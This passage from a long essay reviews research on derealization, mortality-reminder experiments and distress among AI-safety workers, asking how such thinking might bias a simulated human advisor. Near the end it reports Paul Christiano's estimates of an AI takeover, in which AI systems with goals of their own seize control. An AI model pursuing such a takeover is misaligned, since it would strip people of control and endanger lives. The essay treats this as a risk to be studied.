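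The radio comparison is weaker, because although swapping a radio's wires won't bring in new stations, cutting one can easily stop a hum. Billon's own evidence also counts against it. If people can lose their sense of substance and still catch a ball as well as anyone, there was little evolutionary pressure for that sense to be accurate. It may be useful in other ways, perhaps by making people care about what is in front of them, but it could do that without being accurate. And a simulated copy of a healthy man would presumably feel that his desk was solid, although Billon counts a simulated world as a standard example of an unreal one.

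The reply to Chalmers doesn't settle much either. People placed in a world that felt empty might well deny that anything in it existed, but they could be wrong, and Chalmers is asking what would be true. Billon admits that he hasn't shown what is wrong with the traditional arguments. Some arguments for the simulation hypothesis start from guesses about how many simulated minds future computers will run, not from any feeling or intuition about unreality. Hugh would still have to assess those guesses even if his desk felt solid.

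Billon also concedes that most philosophers don't have derealization. He suspects they imitate it because they think a good metaphysician sets aside feelings and personal perspective. A designer might easily tell Hugh to set these aside too, thinking it would make him more objective.

### How thinking keeps the feeling going

Dilkes's doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, *The Biopsychosocial Model of Depersonalisation and Derealisation* (2025), describes a cognitive-behavioural model of how a passing feeling of unreality becomes a lasting disorder. Suppose Hugh's room looks like a stage set after a week of bad sleep. If he blames tiredness, the feeling will probably pass. If he thinks that his brain is damaged or that he is losing control, he becomes anxious and starts watching himself for signs of either. The anxiety brings on more of the feeling, and because he is watching, he notices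 all of it. In one study that Dilkes cites, patients gave fewer ordinary explanations for their symptoms and more catastrophic ones than other people did, and their symptoms eased when something else took their attention.

In this model, feelings of unreality can begin without a philosophical question, but many sufferers blame one. Dilkes took a random sample of posts containing words like "trigger" from two online forums for people with these feelings, and analysed 368 posts by 288 people.

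| What people said set off an episode | People |
|---|---|
| Stress or anxiety | 65 |
| Existential or philosophical thoughts | 51 |
| Mirrors | 29 |
| Lighting | 27 |
| Too little or too much company | 17 |
| Dwelling on the symptoms or on oneself | 16 |
| Poor sleep | 13 |
| Screens | 13 |

About 18% of them named existential or philosophical thoughts. Most described the return of a feeling they already knew, but one person said the feeling began in 2014, after a lot of thinking about physics, neuroscience, philosophy and Buddhism. Another said conversations about free will, the soul or life after death could leave them feeling as if they were operating their body like a machine from the back of their head.

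These posts can't show how often philosophy has this effect, because people it never troubled had no reason to join the forums. Members also read one another's posts and may have learned from them to blame philosophy. Someone whose world starts to feel unreal will probably begin to wonder about reality around the same time, and may have trouble remembering which came first.

Dilkes then surveyed 124 people aged 18 to 30 with clinically significant feelings of unreality. A general habit of rumination, together with sex and other diagnoses, explained only 3.4% of the variation in severity. The figure rose to 12.9% when Dilkes replaced rumination with "hyper-reflexivity", or excessive attention to one's own thoughts and sensations. When the model included both, rumination no longer helped explain severity.

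This seems to support the cognitive-behavioural model, but Dilkes measured hyper-reflexivity by asking how often thoughts about a recent episode had come back uninvited, and people with worse episodes would naturally think about them more. Severity also predicted hyper-reflexivity about as well as hyper-reflexivity predicted severity, and a survey at one point in time can't show whether either one causes the other.

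People with severe symptoms were no more likely than people with milder ones to say that philosophical thoughts would trigger their symptoms (a correlation of 0.07). The correlation was 0.57 for seeing themselves in several mirrors. If philosophical thoughts drove the disorder, one might expect the worst affected to be the most sensitive to them, though such thoughts could still be a trigger for many people in the survey, whatever the severity of their symptoms.

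Childhood adversity seems to matter at least as much as current habits of thought. The number of different kinds of adversity explained 16.1% of the variation in severity in the same kind of analysis. Dilkes also used records of 7,906 people in a long-running British study and found that adversity in the first 11 years of life was associated with feelings of unreality from adolescence into adulthood. Anxiety, depression and rumination did not account for the link.

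*From brooding to detachment* (2021) provides better evidence on timing. It followed 98 people, half of whom had depression, an anxiety disorder or OCD, and who reported their rumination and feelings of unreality over time. The two rose and fell together, and rumination also predicted a later increase in feelings of unreality. The exposure account predicts this order, but something else, such as poor sleep, could have caused both. The link also concerns rumination on any subject, including personal problems such as divorce, and not philosophical questions specifically.

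### Staring at a stove

Prolonged attention to an ordinary object can produce a mild feeling of unreality in healthy people. In *Perseverative and compulsive-like staring causes uncertainty about perception*, Van den Hout, Engelhard and colleagues (2008) had 40 students look at a gas stove or a light bulb for ten seconds and fill in questionnaires. The students then stared at either the same object or the other one for ten minutes, trying not to blink, before looking at the first object again and answering the same questions.

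On a 76-point scale of dissociation, which includes feeling disconnected from one's body, scores rose from about 5 to 19 in students who had stared at the same object and from about 7 to 18 in the rest. Both groups also became less sure of what they were seeing, especially those who had stared at the same object.

Few people, even those with OCD, stare at a stove for ten minutes, so Van den Hout, Engelhard and colleagues (2009) tested shorter periods in *Uncertainty about perception and dissociation after compulsive-like staring*. They divided 80 students into five groups, which stared for 0, 7.5, 15, 30 or 300 seconds. Staring for 30 seconds increased uncertainty about perception 82% as much as staring for 300 seconds, and dissociation 62% as much. Neither increased in the group that didn't stare.

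Ordinary visual effects may explain part of this. Colours fade when people hold their eyes still, and the second questionnaire asked whether the stove's colours had weakened and whether it seemed to be behind fog. Results also vary between laboratories. Dilkes cites an experiment in which staring at a light bulb didn't produce significant depersonalization. And briefly finding a stove dreamlike doesn't amount to a disorder or to doubting that the stove exists.

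The proposed explanation might apply to thinking as well. In their 2008 paper, van den Hout and colleagues suggest that repetition cuts a thing off from its usual associations. They cite experiments in which reading a word like "bomb" helped people recognize related words at first, but not after they had read it 40 times by itself. Giele, Van Den Hout and colleagues, in *Perseveration induces dissociative uncertainty in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, pursued the idea by having 24 people with OCD and 24 without it repeat words 2 or 20 times. This is a guess, but if something similar happens with whole thoughts, someone who spends an afternoon asking "Is this real?" might find that "real" has stopped meaning much.

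Billon cites no experiment that gave people the arguments themselves to see whether they caused feelings of unreality, and Dilkes's evidence about philosophical thoughts comes from sufferers' own accounts. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign healthy adults to spend an afternoon on the simulation hypothesis or on an equally strange subject, such as black holes, and ask everyone how real the world feels beforehand, afterwards and the next day. Without a result like that, the case that arguments can start the feeling in healthy people depends mainly on recollections like the one from 2014. There is more support for the view that brooding prolongs the feeling once it has begun. Distraction often helps, as Hume found with backgammon, and Spiegel mentions loud music or holding a piece of ice.

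### What a detached deliberator might get wrong

Most of Hugh's work might not suffer. If patients perceive and move normally and have only subtle attention problems, he could probably still multiply three probabilities or summarize a report on pandemics. A designer who tested him on such tasks would find little wrong.

His answers about reality are less reliable. Suppose on a good day he thinks there is a 10% chance the world is a simulation, and then it starts to feel like one. The feeling is evidence only if people inside simulations have it more often than people outside, and he has no reason to believe that, so his estimate should stay at 10%. If he treats the feeling as five times as likely in a simulation as outside one, he will report (0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9), or about 36%. An ordinary patient can dismiss this as only a feeling, but Hugh's job is to take the hypothesis seriously.

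He might also come to doubt other people. Dilkes quotes someone with these feelings who sometimes thinks other people do not exist. Even if the world were a simulation, the people in it might still have feelings, but someone to whom everyone looks lifeless could easily assume they don't. If Hugh thought there was only an even chance that strangers could feel anything, he might count harm to a million of them as harm to half a million. An AI that relied on his judgment would then accept much worse harms.

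Whether outcomes matter is probably the hardest question to answer in this state. Many patients feel emotionally numb, and the questionnaire Dilkes used includes an item on whether food still gives any pleasure or disgust. Billon reports evidence that the disorder cuts experience off from emotion. Someone who judges possible futures partly by how he reacts to imagining them might see little difference between a good one and a terrible one. He could then sincerely report that nothing matters much, when in fact he had temporarily lost the ability to feel that things matter.

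Doubting that the world is real might not always make people care less about others. The writer in Scientific American worries that people who think the world is a video game will see no reason to care about poverty or war. Yet he says his own sense of the world's strangeness made him care about people more, though he qualifies this with "That's what I tell myself, anyway."

Numbness could also be hard for others to notice. *From brooding to detachment* includes a warning to clinicians that a ruminating patient who becomes less emotional may be detached rather than better. A designer who checked on Hugh after a bad week and found him calm would face the same problem. Asking whether he was looking forward to dinner might help the designer tell the difference.

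## Experiments that remind people of death or meaninglessness

Psychologists have randomly assigned thousands of people to think about death for a few minutes, mostly to test terror management theory. The theory, which builds on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, holds that people know they will die, that this knowledge could terrify them, and that two things protect them from that terror. One is a cultural worldview, meaning shared beliefs that make life seem meaningful and offer some kind of survival, such as heaven or a nation that outlives its citizens. The other is self-esteem, which people earn by living up to that worldview.

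This is close to Tillich's idea of a protective system, but it leads to a prediction that researchers can test in an hour. People who have just thought about death should defend their worldview more strongly, for instance by becoming friendlier to those who praise their country and more hostile to those who criticize it. If that is true, Hugh might spend a morning thinking about mortality and then judge the next argument by whose side it supports, even if he doesn't feel upset.

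### The standard experiment

The usual procedure has changed little since early experiments such as those by Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues (1990), in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*:

1. Half the participants write about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses, and about what they think will happen to them as they die and once they are dead. The others write about something like dental pain or watching television.
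2. Everyone spends a few minutes on something dull, such as a questionnaire or a neutral passage.
3. In American versions, everyone reads an essay that attacks the United States, often along with one that praises it, and rates the author. Some researchers instead ask how much bail to set for someone arrested for prostitution.

The delay matters because, in the theory, people are supposed to fall back on their worldview only after thoughts of death have left their attention. While the thoughts are still conscious, according to *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19*, people deal with them directly, for example by switching off the news or telling themselves that they aren't in a high-risk group.

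### What happened when other people tried it

For a long time the evidence looked excellent. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes a 2010 meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues that covered 277 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.35, equivalent to a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation between the groups.

Then 21 American laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments with more than 2,200 people. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) was mainly designed to test whether advice from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed. About half the laboratories followed a protocol that experts had helped to write, and the rest designed their own. Neither group found the effect, so the study couldn't show whether the advice helped. The final paper (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) also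 found no effect in the 17 laboratories and 1,550 people left after exclusions.

Critics' two main complaints were about timing and sample size. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original authors had said they wouldn't run the study then. Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski pointed out that the published plan asked for at least 40 people per condition. When they kept only the laboratories that had met this minimum, they found a significant effect.

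Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, tried 45 ways of deciding whom to include, and most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect. They quote Klein's overall estimate as 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. In an earlier summary of the reanalysis, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, Haaf put the estimates between 0.03 and 0.18. The largest of these estimates is about a quarter of the effect size that Burke and colleagues reported.

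Roy Baumeister, a psychologist who has argued with the theory's supporters for over three decades, still believes the basic effect is real because his own laboratory has found it more than a dozen times. His view deserves some weight because he is an opponent, though it would deserve more if we knew how many attempts had failed.

In the most thorough recent review, *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) applied several methods of correcting for unpublished failures to between 643 and 825 studies and got conflicting results. They concluded that some of the effects are real but many may be spurious, and advised anyone planning a replication to assume a correlation of 0.18. The studies averaged about 28 people per group. With groups that small, an experiment would detect a correlation of 0.18 only about a quarter of the time, so many failed experiments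 must be missing from a literature that reports mostly successes.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. It estimates that about 11% of all the experiments, published or not, would have reached statistical significance, with a range from 5% to 21%. Chance alone would produce 5%, so the data can't rule out that every positive result was a fluke. This seems a fair reading of the statistics, but it doesn't show that the results were all flukes.

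The evidence is better for the theory's claim that writing about death makes death easier to think of. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,447 students in 22 laboratories across 11 countries. Some of the students filled in word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Out of a possible six death words, those who had written about death completed 0.17 more on average than those who had written about dental pain. Students who first read a short article about a renovated hotel and answered questions on it produced fewer death words than those who went straight to the task, although the theory's supporters usually expect a delay to strengthen the effect.

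Thinking about his own mortality for a few minutes might leave death slightly more on Hugh's mind, but there is little reason to think it would make him noticeably more partisan. Treger and colleagues included his sort of question in the first of their five failed replications, where 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end. Their bail amounts and essay ratings didn't differ significantly from those of people who wrote about losing all their friends and family, or about dental pain.

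### Whether people feel worse afterwards

Terror management theory fits awkwardly with the exposure account, because it usually predicts little immediate distress. If the psychological defences work, a person can describe their own corpse and report an ordinary mood five minutes later. Many researchers came to treat this lack of distress as established. *Putting the Terror in Terror Management Theory* notes that, until recently, hundreds of studies had supported the theory but few had tested its central claim that awareness of death causes anxiety.

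In *Toward a Greater Understanding of the Emotional Dynamics of the Mortality Salience*, Lambert, Eadeh and colleagues (2014) reviewed 336 studies and thought the case that reminders of death cause no distress was weaker than people supposed. In four experiments of their own, using measures they considered better suited, writing about death made people feel worse, and especially more afraid. In three studies in Japan, 戸谷 and 中島 (2017) found that reminders of death worsened people's mood but didn't make them defend their culture.

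In the second study by Treger and colleagues, by contrast, after the usual delay the 103 participants rated their fear at 1.66 out of 7 if they had written about death and 1.99 if they had written about dental pain. The difference could easily be chance, and an analysis that took age into account found more fear in the death group. If reminders of death cause a small fright that fades within minutes, that might explain why some researchers detect it and others don't.

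*Adjusting to death* (2010) describes eight studies in which thoughts of death lowered satisfaction with life and sense of meaning, and raised anxiety, only in people with low self-esteem, and only once they had stopped paying attention to the thoughts. If that's right, Hugh would be at most risk just after he finished a question about death and moved on to something else. But these studies belong to the literature that has replicated badly, and Treger and colleagues found no sign that self-esteem changed how much fear the writing caused.

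Long practice might help too. Puvia, Simione and colleagues (2026), in *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience*, compared 24 Iranian Sufis, whose tradition dwells on death, with 31 people who didn't meditate. After writing about death, the Sufis were less anxious, even though death-related words came to them more easily, and those with more years of practice were calmer still. This counts against a simple version of the exposure account. However, the study didn't assign people to Sufi practice, and those who found it unbearable had presumably left. The researchers also measured anxiety only after the reminder, so the Sufis may have been calmer to begin with. Their tradition also calls death a "wedding night", a union with God, which gives them an answer that Hugh would not have.

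### Threats to meaning

Some psychologists think death is only one of many things that can threaten people's sense of meaning. Travis Proulx and Steven Heine argue that people need the world to make sense, and that when something violates that expectation, they look for order somewhere else. In a 2009 experiment, Proulx and Heine gave students either an absurd story adapted from Kafka or a version that made sense. The students then studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules, and tried to pick out new strings that followed the same rules. Those who had read the absurd story picked more strings and were more accurate. Students who had argued that they had two different selves showed a similar effect.

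These experiments are weak evidence that a little absurdity sharpens the mind. They were small and date from the same period as much of the work on death reminders, and a baffling story isn't a serious argument that nothing matters. Heine later helped to write the 2025 review by Chen and colleagues. If the result holds, it could also cause trouble for a deliberator, since someone eager to find order may find it where there isn't any, as Carla perhaps did with her theory of history.

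Reminding people of death made their lives seem more meaningful to them in some experiments and less meaningful in others.

### Anxiety scales and later illness

Experiments this short can't show who becomes ill later. Researchers would have to measure fears in people who are well and then follow them for years to find that out.

Carl Weems and colleagues turned Tillich's three kinds of anxiety into a questionnaire of 13 true-or-false statements, and people with high scores tend to report more depression and anxiety. One of the statements combines thinking often about death with being made anxious by it, so someone who often thinks about death but feels fine would have to answer "false". A scale like this is useful for finding people who are already troubled, but it can't show that the thinking caused the trouble.

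No study seems to have measured death anxiety in healthy people and then tracked who developed a disorder. The closest is the six-month survey by Anoschin and colleagues, which found a tiny link between reflection on meaning and later depression. This gap is serious because clinicians who see death anxiety in their patients can't tell from that alone whether the anxiety or the disorder came first.

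### Seven weeks of thinking about death

A randomized trial at the University of Innsbruck came closer to Hugh's situation. The researchers screened volunteers for depression and anxiety, then assigned 51 people to spend seven weeks on their own mortality and 47 to fill in questionnaires only. The first group:

- completed sentences such as "When I think of my death, I …";
- described an ideal death;
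- wrote an essay as if they had four weeks to live;
- did an hour's Buddhist meditation on death;
- visited a funeral home, and planned their own funeral.

That adds up to about five and a half hours. About four weeks after the last task, the group was less afraid of dying and accepted it more than before, but their attitudes towards being dead hadn't changed. Whether they found life more meaningful depended on how religious they were. Five of them had dropped out by then, compared with six of the people who only answered questions, so the tasks don't seem to have driven many away.

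This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the idea that dwelling on death harms healthy people. But the comparison group did nothing in particular, and participants could discuss their reactions with one another, which Hugh might not be able to do. The tasks were also personal and specific. The psychologist Philip Cozzolino has suggested that vivid reflection on one's own death encourages growth, while the two abstract questions in the standard experiment provoke defensiveness. This distinction resembles the one between "how" and "why" thinking.

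In courses about death, the way people approach the subject also matters, though reviewers disagree about how much. Durlak and Riesenberg concluded in 1991 that courses built around personal exercises reduced fear of death, while lectures tended to increase it. Maglio and Robinson found in 1994 that fear rose on average after both kinds of course, but rose more after lectures. A 2018 meta-analysis by Menzies and colleagues found that such courses had no significant effect.

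### Therapies for people who are dying

The psychiatrist William Breitbart developed meaning-centred psychotherapy for patients with advanced cancer, for whom death is a real prospect rather than a thought experiment. He drew on the work of Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who had survived the Nazi concentration camps. Over eight weekly sessions, a group discusses what has given their lives meaning, how cancer has changed that, and what they will leave behind.

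In a 2015 trial, Breitbart and colleagues randomly assigned 253 patients to meaning-centred group therapy or an ordinary support group. Patients in the meaning-centred groups improved more in quality of life, depression, hopelessness and the wish to die sooner, by small to moderate amounts, but not in anxiety. For these patients, facing the question of meaning with a trained guide seems to have helped more than company alone.

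In a trial of Managing Cancer and Living Meaningfully, another therapy that addresses mortality and meaning, general supportive counselling reduced depression and distress equally well. This makes it less clear which part of these therapies helps. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from having a kind, attentive listener.

These trials show that people can face such questions in terrible circumstances without breaking down, which we would not expect if a strong version of the exposure account were true. We learn less from them about the quality of Hugh's answers. A therapist has done well if the patient finds life worth living, whether or not the patient's reasons would satisfy a philosopher. If Hugh reported after the same sessions that life is meaningful, a designer would have to wonder whether he had discovered this or been helped to feel it.

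### From minutes to months

Hugh's 27 years of work come to about 80,000 hours, which is 480,000 times as long as the standard writing task if that takes ten minutes. Participants also write down only what they already think, and no one makes them reach a conclusion or tells them that an AI will act on it. A null result after ten minutes therefore provides almost no evidence about how the work affects Hugh. The Innsbruck trial provides slightly more, but its five and a half hours are still less than one of his working days.

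The short experiments are much more relevant to a copy that works for 15 minutes and then ends. They suggest that most such copies of most people would be fine, though they might briefly feel more afraid.

Averages can hide rare reactions, though. If one person in a hundred reacted very strongly to such a question, and their answers shifted by two standard deviations while nobody else's changed, the group average would move by only 0.02 standard deviations. That is far too little for even Many Labs 4 to detect. Hugh could be that person, so it would be worth trying the questions on him before copying him.

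## Distress among people who work on AI catastrophe

People who work on AI risk may spend forty hours a week, for years, thinking about how everyone could die. That is far more exposure than any experiment with reminders of death provides, so if long exposure does harm, the harm should be visible in this group. But these people chose the work, and they also worry about managers, deadlines and rent, so any distress they feel may have other causes.

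### The 2026 survey

Spencer Greenberg founded Clearer Thinking, a website that offers psychological tools, and his team surveyed about 80 people who work on large global problems. He discussed the survey in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), an interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on such problems. He said that 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Respondents were typically 25 to 45 years old and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

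| Problem | Respondents who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (secretly fearing that one isn't good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death (their own or other people's) | 22% |

The median respondent picked six problems from the list. Just over half (52%) said their problems hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depression. Greenberg gave no figure for this, so it's hard to know how few. If he is right, most respondents resemble Ana, who suffers but has no disorder, except that her work was as good as ever. (Someone can also get less done without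 judging any worse.)

People on the EA Forum, a discussion site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, soon cited these figures as evidence about AI safety workers. But Clearer Thinking had invited people who worked, or had worked, on existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health, and biological or nuclear safety. Someone who watches factory farm footage all day may feel guilty and sleep badly without thinking about extinction. Greenberg and Rodriguez don't separate the results by field, so nobody can tell from their figures whether AI safety workers do better or worse than the rest.

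The invitation also said that the survey was about psychological challenges, which would tend to attract people who had them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people do this kind of work and 300 of them feel guilty about it. If 15% of those who feel guilty respond and 5% of the others do, the survey gets 45 guilty respondents and 35 others. Guilt would then appear in 56% of responses, though only 30% of the whole group feel it. Chance would also add an error of about 11 percentage points either way for a sample of 80.

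The order of the problems is probably more reliable than the percentages, since a sample biased towards troubled people would raise most of the percentages. The five most common problems could come from almost any demanding job. Fear of death, the problem most obviously connected with extinction, came last, and only about 9% of respondents mentioned it when they described their difficulties in their own words.

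### A constant low-grade emergency

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They told her that an initial high often comes before the distress. Rodriguez had experienced this herself when she felt she had learned something important that few people took seriously, and she had enjoyed the ideas as much as a good science fiction novel. Later, some people settle into a "chronic, low-grade emergency state", in which they watch for danger, compulsively check the news and social media, and feel that they can't slow down. Eventually, the stress may turn into burnout, sometimes alternating with bursts of frantic work. Other people become hopeless.

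This account comes second-hand, from therapists who only see people who want help, so it can't show how many people follow this course. But the order is relevant to anyone planning to reset Hugh, because if he has never thought seriously about AI catastrophe, an afternoon with the subject might excite him more than it frightens him. That wouldn't necessarily make it safer, since Carla felt wonderful when she wrote down 90%.

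Greenberg thinks that constant news checking keeps the fear going. He compares it to the behavior of a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend studies the weather reports and only boards when the weather is perfect, so he learns only that flying is safe if he checks the weather. Ben has the same problem with the stove, though a person whose job involves AI does need some of the news. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, the article someone checks only reminds them of a danger they already knew about.

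Guilt may also sustain the sense of emergency. One respondent wrote that the world's needs never run out, so "no amount of work registers as enough". Rodriguez noticed that her guilt also had less noble sources. She liked to think she was one of the few people who could make a difference, and she wanted her manager to admire her. She now thinks a few extra hours of work in a given week won't decide whether humanity survives.

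Where people live seems to change the experience. In the San Francisco Bay Area, someone might discuss AI with colleagues at lunch, with housemates at home and with friends at a party. One newcomer there burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career, though they had already found it hard to separate work from the rest of their life. Someone living far from the Bay Area complained that almost nobody around them understood. They also said that trying to help with AI safety upset them in a way that animal welfare and poverty hadn't, but suspected that they had been better at shutting those out.

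Some people feel better once they take up the work. Several survey respondents said their anxiety fell when they began doing something about the problem, even something small. A couple complained that they could report how hard the work was on their mental health but not that it had helped. A therapist who sees effective altruists writes that they rarely feel lost, a feeling that was common among other clients.

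These people became less distressed after they went from reading about catastrophe to working on it, which is hard to explain if distress simply increases with exposure. Presumably being able to act helped. Hugh might not get the same benefit if he types his answers into a computer and never learns what anyone did with them.

### The subject or the job

One commenter on the EA Forum suspected that people blamed their distress on the subject of their work because it seemed more flattering and romantic to suffer over humanity's future than from long hours, rivalry and an uncertain career. The commenter compared Greenberg's figures with those for PhD students and postdocs, and many looked similar. If researchers in unrelated fields are just as unhappy, thinking about extinction may not add much distress.

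Another commenter replied that young academics have poor pay, too many competitors and no job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety workers are equally distressed without those problems, something else must be distressing them, and the subject of their work is an obvious possible cause.

The reply was that much AI safety work isn't secure at all. A third contribution to the thread cited an estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers at AI safety organizations in 2025, and a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only weeks or months. The first figure is probably too low, and the second counts people passing through, so they aren't directly comparable. One training programme had tracked 18 fellows for five months after their extra funding ended. Six were doing independent research and three were unemployed.

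Some of the academic figures are less closely comparable than they first seem. The commenter gave rates of 24% for depression and 17% for anxiety among PhD students, citing nine studies of 15,626 students for both. The rates match those in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, but those nine studies cover only anxiety, and the depression rate comes from 16 studies of 23,469 students. Results also varied widely between the studies. In *Mental Health Among Spanish Doctoral Students*, a survey of 1,265 people at one university in Barcelona, 46.5% scored above the cut-off for symptoms of depression and 40.6% above the cut-off for anxiety.

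The commenter's 24% figure for loneliness comes from *Doctoral researchers’ mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 222 doctoral researchers about life during Germany's COVID-19 lockdown, an unusually lonely time for almost everyone. The pandemic also affected the survey behind another figure, that 51% of postdocs had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. Imposter feelings do seem common in both groups. Clarke and Hartley's *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* describes them as widespread in doctoral education and strongly linked to distress.

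A more serious problem is that the two sets of figures often measure different things. The 54% in Greenberg's survey ticked anxiety or worry as one of their difficulties, while the 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms. It would be fairer to compare the PhD figure with Greenberg's remark that very few respondents seemed to have a disorder. By that measure, his respondents may be healthier than PhD students, but he gave no number to show by how much.

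Surveys can also give higher rates of mental illness in a profession than medical records do. In *PhD Studies Hurt Mental Health, But Less than Previously Feared*, Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues (2024) used Swedish records and found that about 7% of PhD students received medication or a diagnosis for depression in a given year, and about 5% for anxiety. Both figures are less than a third of the usual survey estimates. Part of the gap arises because many unhappy people never see a doctor. But after Keloharju and colleagues adjusted for the difference in method, their figures were still 43% of the usual estimate for depression and 72% for anxiety. They criticize earlier research for relying on small, mixed samples with no proper comparison group, and Greenberg's survey has the same weaknesses.

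The most useful academic evidence comes from tracking the same people over time. In *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025) examined psychiatric medication prescriptions for every PhD student in Sweden. Before starting, future students used this medication about as much as similar people with a master's degree. In a 2024 working paper, Bergvall and colleagues estimate that use had risen by 40% by the fifth year, about the length of a PhD, and it then fell noticeably. Another version of the study, with the same title, adds that PhD students still used less medication than a matched sample of the general population.

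Doing a PhD can apparently wear people down, even though very few PhD students can be studying human extinction. The students weren't noticeably worse off before they started, so it is also hard to blame the kind of person who does a PhD. This favours the commenter who blamed ordinary working conditions, but it leaves open whether thinking about extinction makes the distress worse.

Job insecurity and the belief that everyone may die could easily both contribute to distress in the same person. A fellow whose funding ends in March has a career reason to work on Sunday, and the belief makes it harder to justify taking the day off. One programme manager in the field suspected that burnout is high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because the stakes make it hard to disengage. A better study would follow people from before they entered AI safety and compare those in permanent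 jobs with those on short fellowships. It would also need a comparison group from outside the field, perhaps software engineers of the same age with equally insecure contracts.

This disagreement matters in practice to the designer of a simulated Hugh. He has no rivals and no grant to renew, so he should escape the distress if insecure careers cause most of it. If the stakes cause most of it, he will be worse off than the people in the survey, because far more depends on what he writes.

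### When fear fits the facts

Some of this distress may be a reasonable response to the risk rather than a symptom. In November 2026, Christiano, who devised HCH, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). At the same event, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that we don't know how to keep it under control.

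By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying that many people would be reasonably likely to die during the transition or shortly afterwards. Days later, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. (He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.)

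If he is right about the 10%, and a takeover would have a 50% chance (an invented figure) of killing any particular person, that person has a 5% chance of dying from it within a year. A healthy 40-year-old has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying in a year from any cause. If a doctor told that 40-year-old they had a 5% chance of dying within a year, nobody would find their fear odd.

Well-informed people disagree about the risk, and Greenberg sees this as a reason to treat any estimate as tentative. The disagreement doesn't settle whether anxious people overestimate the danger, and a therapist can't show that a fear is mistaken just by pointing out that it is unpleasant. In a common exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy, the patient lists the evidence for and against a frightening thought. Greenberg says this works well for someone who fears that an unanswered text means a friend has stopped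 liking them. It is much less helpful for someone who has spent years on the evidence about AI and concluded that the danger is real.

A better test might be whether good news reduces the fear. If a researcher reads convincing evidence that a problem she dreaded has a solution and feels no relief, her fear probably no longer depends on how great the danger is. The same would be true if she couldn't stop thinking about the subject during an evening with friends.

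Even when some fear is fitting, it isn't obvious how much. Rodriguez was drawn to the idea that her fear should be proportionate to the problem, but nobody can be a million times more frightened by eight billion deaths than by eight thousand. Greenberg used a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, asking her where she would set a magic dial that controlled her fear. She said she would turn it down a lot, but not to zero.

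The dial helps people decide how much fear they want, which is a slightly different question from how much fear is fitting. An offer of a thousand dollars to admire a dull film would give you a good reason to try, but it wouldn't make the film less dull. Likewise, fear can harm a person's work and still be a correct response to the danger.

Greenberg's point about grief is more helpful. A man whose wife died three days ago may eat breakfast without thinking about her, then be overwhelmed that afternoon. His calm at breakfast doesn't mean he didn't love her. Appropriate feelings about a terrible fact normally come and go, so a person can believe that the risk of AI catastrophe is 10% and feel fine most of the time without being in denial. Greenberg also mentions his grandfather, who fought the Nazis despite having good reason to fear they would take over the world.

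Despair is harder to justify than fear. Christiano's estimate still leaves about a 90% chance that no takeover happens within the year, and he thinks something can be done. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. Greenberg argues more generally that anyone certain of doom is overconfident, and that anyone who isn't certain has grounds for hope. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify much hope, since even a one-in-a-million chance of survival would rule out certainty. A person might also be hopeful about humanity while reasonably doubting that their own work will matter.

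Rodriguez deals with this by acting as if effort makes a difference. Her choices don't affect the outcome if humanity is doomed whatever she does or was never in danger, so she plans for the remaining possibilities. This is a sensible way to choose a job, but Hugh would get the wrong answer if he used it to estimate the overall risk. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity is doomed regardless, a 50% chance that there is no danger, and a 40% chance that the outcome depends on effort, in which case humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. The overall risk is 10% plus half of 40%, or 30%. If he considered only the worlds where effort matters, he would report 50%.

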